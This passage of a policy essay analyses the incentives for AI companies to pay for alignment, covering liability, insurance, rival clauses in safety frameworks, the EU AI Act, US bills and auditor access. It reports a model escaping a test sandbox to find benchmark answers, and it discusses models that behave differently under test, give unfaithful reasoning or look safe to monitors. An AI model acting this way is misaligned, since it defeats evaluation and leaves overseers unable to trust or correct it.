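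In the model, halving the alignment tax, the capability a team gives up for safety, has the same effect as doubling μ. For five teams that know nothing, that would reduce the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can respond to what goes wrong.

### When cheaper safety brings more risk

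In other models, developers use better safety methods to increase capability instead of safety. In an invented example, a developer earns $10 million for each unit of capability, and an accident would cost it $500 million. The chance of an accident is 1% at one unit and rises with the square of capability, so the developer earns most on average by stopping at one unit. Then a new method halves the chance of an accident at every level. The developer now earns most on average at two units, where the chance of an accident is 2%, up from 1% before the new method.

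This result depends on extra capability remaining as valuable as before. If the developer had no use for a second unit, the new method would reduce the risk to 0.5%. Railroads running longer trains after adopting the air brake is a milder case of the same effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) has a related finding, that cheaper computing makes evenly matched developers less safe if extra resources improve performance faster than safety.

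Fear of a catastrophe can slow developers down when the harm falls on whoever took the risk, as in the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where careful developers pay more and move more slowly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that a catastrophe would hit every competitor, whoever caused it. A developer that holds back then gets little protection while its rivals go ahead, so players race however large the catastrophe would be. A brakeman's employer was closer to the first situation once the law made it pay for injuries, but developers of very capable AI may be closer to the second.

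### Why the history might apply

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for treating AI as a "normal technology". They argue that new AI methods may arrive quickly but that people and organizations take decades to adopt them, as factories did with electric motors. They say adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Of the roughly 50 uses they examined of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

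Their example is a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it had learned was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use when the doctor has not yet noticed the illness. Failures like this are visible and limited, so hospitals and regulators have time to demand something better. If most AI risks are of this kind, the record of boilers and airliners is a good guide for AI.

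The argument is strong for hospitals and courts, which can refuse to buy a product. It is weaker for misuse, because a hacker needs nobody's approval to adopt a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor also attribute most of the risk to the use of AI rather than its development. But Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online. The escape did little damage, but it happened during testing, when customers' caution could not have prevented it.

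### Why it might not

Repeated accidents led to the adoption of most of the older devices. Engineers could count crushed hands or crashes, fit a device, and count again. Even in the dispute over airliner fuel tanks, investigators had wreckage to study. AI also produces small accidents, such as the Kimi escape, but these help prevent a large one only if they have the same causes. A system might behave well while people can correct it and badly once they can't, in which case its good record would be misleading.

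Speed is another difference. In the older cases, a binding rule often came decades after a working design, whereas Kimi's score on Moonshot's hacking test rose from 33% to 81% in a single upgrade, even after the company removed the training material. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for every user overnight, while shipowners needed some 20 years to replace their fleets. That advantage disappears once people have downloaded the model, since nobody can recall the copies.

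The most serious difference is that an AI model might conceal its own faults. A tanker works the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. Volkswagen's diesels ran cleaner during emissions tests, but engineers had programmed them to, and investigators could eventually question those engineers. A model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it or knowing. *Beyond Training* notes that models' written reasoning sometimes does not match how they reached an answer, so reading it may not reveal the problem. The eight zeros on the Minuteman panels, which went unnoticed outside the Air Force for years, are a closer parallel to this kind of fault than seat belts are.

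### Which cases people remember

The historical record is also a biased sample. Governments eventually required 12 of the 13 designs in the table near the start, either by name or through a limit, but that does not mean a safer design has a 92% chance of success. Historians and regulators write more about cases that ended in a remedy, because those leave laws, hearings and a before-and-after comparison. Suppose 20 of 40 hazards were remedied, and people wrote about 18 of those but only two of the others. The written cases would show a 90% success rate when the true rate was 50%.

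The bias can also run the other way. The famous cases probably exaggerate how long adoption usually takes, because there was no fight to write about when a safer design was only slightly more expensive and everyone adopted it quickly. No historical case can include a disaster that left nobody to record it, so the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is reassuring, but less so than a similar record for a hazard that could have killed a few people at a time.

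Because of how these cases were selected, the share of safer designs that prevailed is almost useless for predicting whether costly alignment methods will be adopted. Selection is less of a problem when studying causes within a single case, such as why the same safety devices went into new nuclear weapons within a few years, but the question of fitting them to old ones wasn't settled until 1990.

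## Judging the pressures on AI companies to pay for alignment

We can judge how strongly the pressures that pushed carmakers, shipowners and railroads to adopt safer technology now act on AI companies, although we cannot tell from past success rates whether these companies will pay for alignment. In late 2026, several of those pressures affect AI companies, but most reward something other than alignment.

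### A method that costs 10% more

Suppose a hypothetical alignment method adds 10% to the computing a company needs to serve its customers, so the cost premium (c) is $100 on each $1,000 unit of computing. If the method prevents one accident per ten million units, and each accident would do $2 billion of external harm, it saves outsiders $200 per unit, twice what it costs.

The company expects to pay for a tenth of that harm, so it saves $20. Customers will pay $30 more for a more reliable product, and the company saves another $10 by rerunning fewer failed tasks. Its total gain is $60, so it declines unless a rule requires it to accept. It would accept without a rule if customers offered $70 instead of $30, or if it had to pay for 30% of the harm.

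### What customers pay for

Business customers care about errors. In a McKinsey survey from November 2025, about half of respondents whose companies used AI reported at least one bad consequence, most often from inaccurate output. This gives developers a reason to pay for methods that make a model more dependable. But a bank gains almost nothing from buying a model that is less likely to help a terrorist elsewhere.

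Some contracts similarly give AI suppliers a reason to avoid the failures their customers get sued for, which are rarely the most dangerous ones. Microsoft promises to cover customers' costs if someone sues them for copyright infringement over its AI's output, but only if they leave its built-in filters on. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit.

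Some buyers want fewer safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan includes the Pentagon among the risks Anthropic described to investors. Although the dispute was about permitted uses rather than alignment, v was negative for that customer.

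The public is more supportive. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. But people can support such rules without paying for protection on their own, like the hockey players who would have worn helmets if the league required them.

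### Lawsuits, and insurers who would rather not

Families have begun to sue over harm to chatbot users. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, and in January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several similar cases. These families knew which product was involved and could read the conversations. But the victim of a cyberattack would struggle to show which model the attacker used, let alone that a better-aligned model would have refused.

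European law is about to make some injury claims easier to win. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective program will not have to prove that its maker was careless, though they must still show that the program was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

The largest developers can pay for a lot of damage. Mowshowitz puts the money Anthropic has on hand at $131 billion, more than the Fukushima disaster cost the public. For the $2 billion accident in the example, s therefore depends on what victims can prove, not on the company's assets. In a $1 trillion disaster, that money would cover at most 13% of the harm. Victims would also have to compete for it with Anthropic's suppliers, because the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

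Insurance adds little pressure for now. Anthropic told investors that insurers might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Ordinary businesses are also losing insurance cover for AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes AI exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that many other policies do not mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the government to help build a market for AI insurance,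 which Allen thinks would speed up adoption.

A company that loses its insurance has more reason to be careful, but it also loses the insurer's inspections, which might have shown it what to fix. A few start-ups are trying to bring those inspections back. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, for example, requires an audit against its own standard before insuring an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself.

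The market for AI-specific insurance is small. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said that "most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies" (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). Hinton also reports that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, insurers cannot reuse their old checklists as they are. The new policies mostly cover wrong answers and leaked data, so insurers will learn little from them about models that deceive their developers.

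### Promises with a clause about rivals

Several developers' safety policies depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 warned that the company's use of its own safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

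Anthropic's earlier policy had a comparable clause. In February 2026 the company went further and gave up its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development.

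Anthropic's finances strengthen that motive. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company tells investors in its October filing that it will lose to rivals unless AI can take over the work of improving AI. EconoTimes reports that the filing also lists additional safety testing as a possible threat to the company's competitive position.

The companies' reasoning is sound for some dangers. If a rival gives away a model that helps people build weapons, criminals can use that model, so another company's filter against misuse prevents fewer attacks (r falls), and the company could reasonably relax that filter. The same reasoning doesn't work for alignment, because a company's own uncontrollable model is no safer when a rival releases a second one.

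### Shared standards without much force

A common standard should help if companies are willing to do more as long as their rivals do too. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the approach as self-regulation.

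*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed on. By 31 December, each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

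Railroad car builders settled on one coupler shape that everyone could copy. AI companies will each write their own minimum standards, so they cannot tell how much their rivals are spending on alignment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several of these companies, publishes guidance but cannot force anyone to follow it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal backing. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains how to comply with a law that binds companies whether or not they sign. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should assess severe risks, including loss of control, and in many cases bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the code created legal uncertainty.

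### Conditions for reaching a market

The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The two American state laws in the table also apply to developers based outside those states.

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Highest fine | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide sales, or €15 million if higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
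| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with most incident reports due in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

The state laws mostly hold a company to what it has published and set no required level of safety for models, so a company that promises little can comply easily. This makes a clause about rivals more useful to a developer, because the clause can permit what would otherwise be a broken promise. The fines are also trivial for a company with $131 billion on hand.

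The EU has more leverage because it can restrict or withdraw a developer's model as well as fine the developer. Suppose it required the 10% method for every model sold in the EU. The company in the example sells ten million units a year, three million of them in the EU. Its European and American competitors would face the same cost on European sales, so prices there would rise by about $70 (the $100 premium, less $20 saved on liability and $10 on operation), and no company would lose European customers by complying.

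Whether users outside Europe also get the method depends on how it works. If it is a check that runs on each answer, the company can switch it on for European users only. If training has built it into the model, the company must either use it everywhere or maintain a second model. Using it everywhere would cost $40 on each of the other seven million units, or $280 million a year, so the company would do so only if a second model cost more.

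| Rule | Where the company uses the method | External harm prevented per year | Change in yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | None | None |
| EU rule, check on each answer | EU only | $600 million | Roughly none |
| EU rule, one model for everyone | Everywhere | $2 billion | –$280 million |
| Rule shared by every market | Everywhere | $2 billion | Roughly none |

A method built into training can therefore spread from one market with strict rules to others, as the double hull did, while companies may use a filter only in the market that requires it. The table is based on the assumption that sales change little when prices rise.

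Under the shared rule, a company that secretly dropped the method would save $70 a unit, or $700 million a year. If it charges $2,000 a unit, its sales are $20 billion, and a fine at the EU's maximum rate would be $600 million. Even if regulators caught and fined it every year, it would still gain $100 million a year, so the threat of losing the market has to be the main deterrent.

### Whether rules hand the lead to China

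A rule that bound only companies based in one country would be much worse for them. They would pay for the method on every sale, while foreign rivals sold to the same customers without it. American officials often raise this objection. President Trump withdrew a draft order on AI in May 2026 after reportedly worrying that it would hinder American developers competing with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026). The draft would have asked developers to share advanced models with the government up to 90 days before release. The version he signed in June cut the period to 30 days, a change that CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* links to concern about the country's edge over China.

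History supports part of the objection. American CFC producers lost business abroad when the United States restricted aerosols and Europe did not. But the tanker law also applied to foreign ships, and an international rule soon followed. The outcome depended on whether a country's rule covered only its own producers or everyone selling to its customers.

AI gives an importing country less leverage than oil did. Chinese developers have a large home market, people can download an open-weight model without it passing through anything like a port, and armies do not need access to foreign consumers. But Moonshot gave up some of Kimi's hacking ability even though no American rule required it, so Chinese companies will not necessarily refuse every sacrifice for safety.

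The size of the premium matters as well. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every year, a method that needs 10% more sets a developer back about seven weeks, and this delay does not grow from year to year. It could decide a very close race, but it would hardly matter to a developer with a one-year lead. A method that needs ten times the computing would set a developer back more than three years, and the objection would then be hard to answer without an agreement that included the rivals.

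### Anthropic's draft and its critics

No AI developer would gain from a ban as DuPont did, because none sells alignment as a separate product that rivals would have to buy. Auditors and insurers would gain, but they are still small. Developers that already spend heavily on safety have a weaker interest than DuPont had, but they would benefit from a common rule because it would raise their rivals' costs more than their own.

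Their lobbying partly fits this. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a political group that favors AI safeguards. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements in place of compliance with state rules, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group opposed to strict state rules.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill's main test, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's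 controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects objections to Anthropic's bill. Evaluators would need no license, so the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving it on sale. The bill would also override several state laws without letting the Commerce Department set stronger standards later.

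Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. In June the government had used export controls to force two of its models, Fable and Mythos, off the public market, which the Center for American Progress calls unprecedented. A court can protect a developer from an arbitrary order. But these reasons do not justify asking the court to weigh only one side. A company confident in its safety should also be able to accept licensed auditors.

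*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying. Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants in law, partly because the company's ideas on pacing AI development were too new to put into legislative language. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes visceral anger among safety advocates, after which the company promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

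### Approval before release

The June order created a formally voluntary review of unreleased models. K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Yet within weeks the government had used the review to shape the release terms of two powerful models, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies could use new models, although a White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

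This is real pressure, but it does little for alignment. The order's benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking, so a developer can satisfy officials by limiting who gets access to the model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by September. In October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Developers have little reason to invest in meeting an unpublished standard that officials can change.

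Congress has three more definite proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. The table adds Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who tests models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | By blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | By refusing the approval that every advanced model would need |
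| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a court, for 45 days |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change a developer's calculation. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which raises s. It would also let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow, so a company would gain less by skimping on safety to get ahead. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is shorter than the seven years railroads had to fit couplers but long enough for the AI industry to release several new models.

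None of the three was law by early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in mid-September none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation, so a bill might need enough votes to override a veto. But the proposals are getting stricter. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the July version of the FRONTIER Act aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

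### What evaluators get to see

All of these proposals require someone who can tell an aligned model from one that merely passes tests. So far, outsiders have worked with what developers choose to show them. When the nonprofit METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered its questions about training. METR could not check those answers, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. General Motors had similar rights over the Bureau of Mines' manuscripts on leaded gasoline.

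The auditors that companies must hire by 31 December could do better, depending on their contracts. An auditor should be able to examine the models a company uses internally as well as those it sells, because a model that helps build its successor can do harm before any customer sees it. The auditor also needs the training records, which may show whether developers have trained a model to look safe to a monitor. It should be free to publish its findings and a list of what the company withheld.
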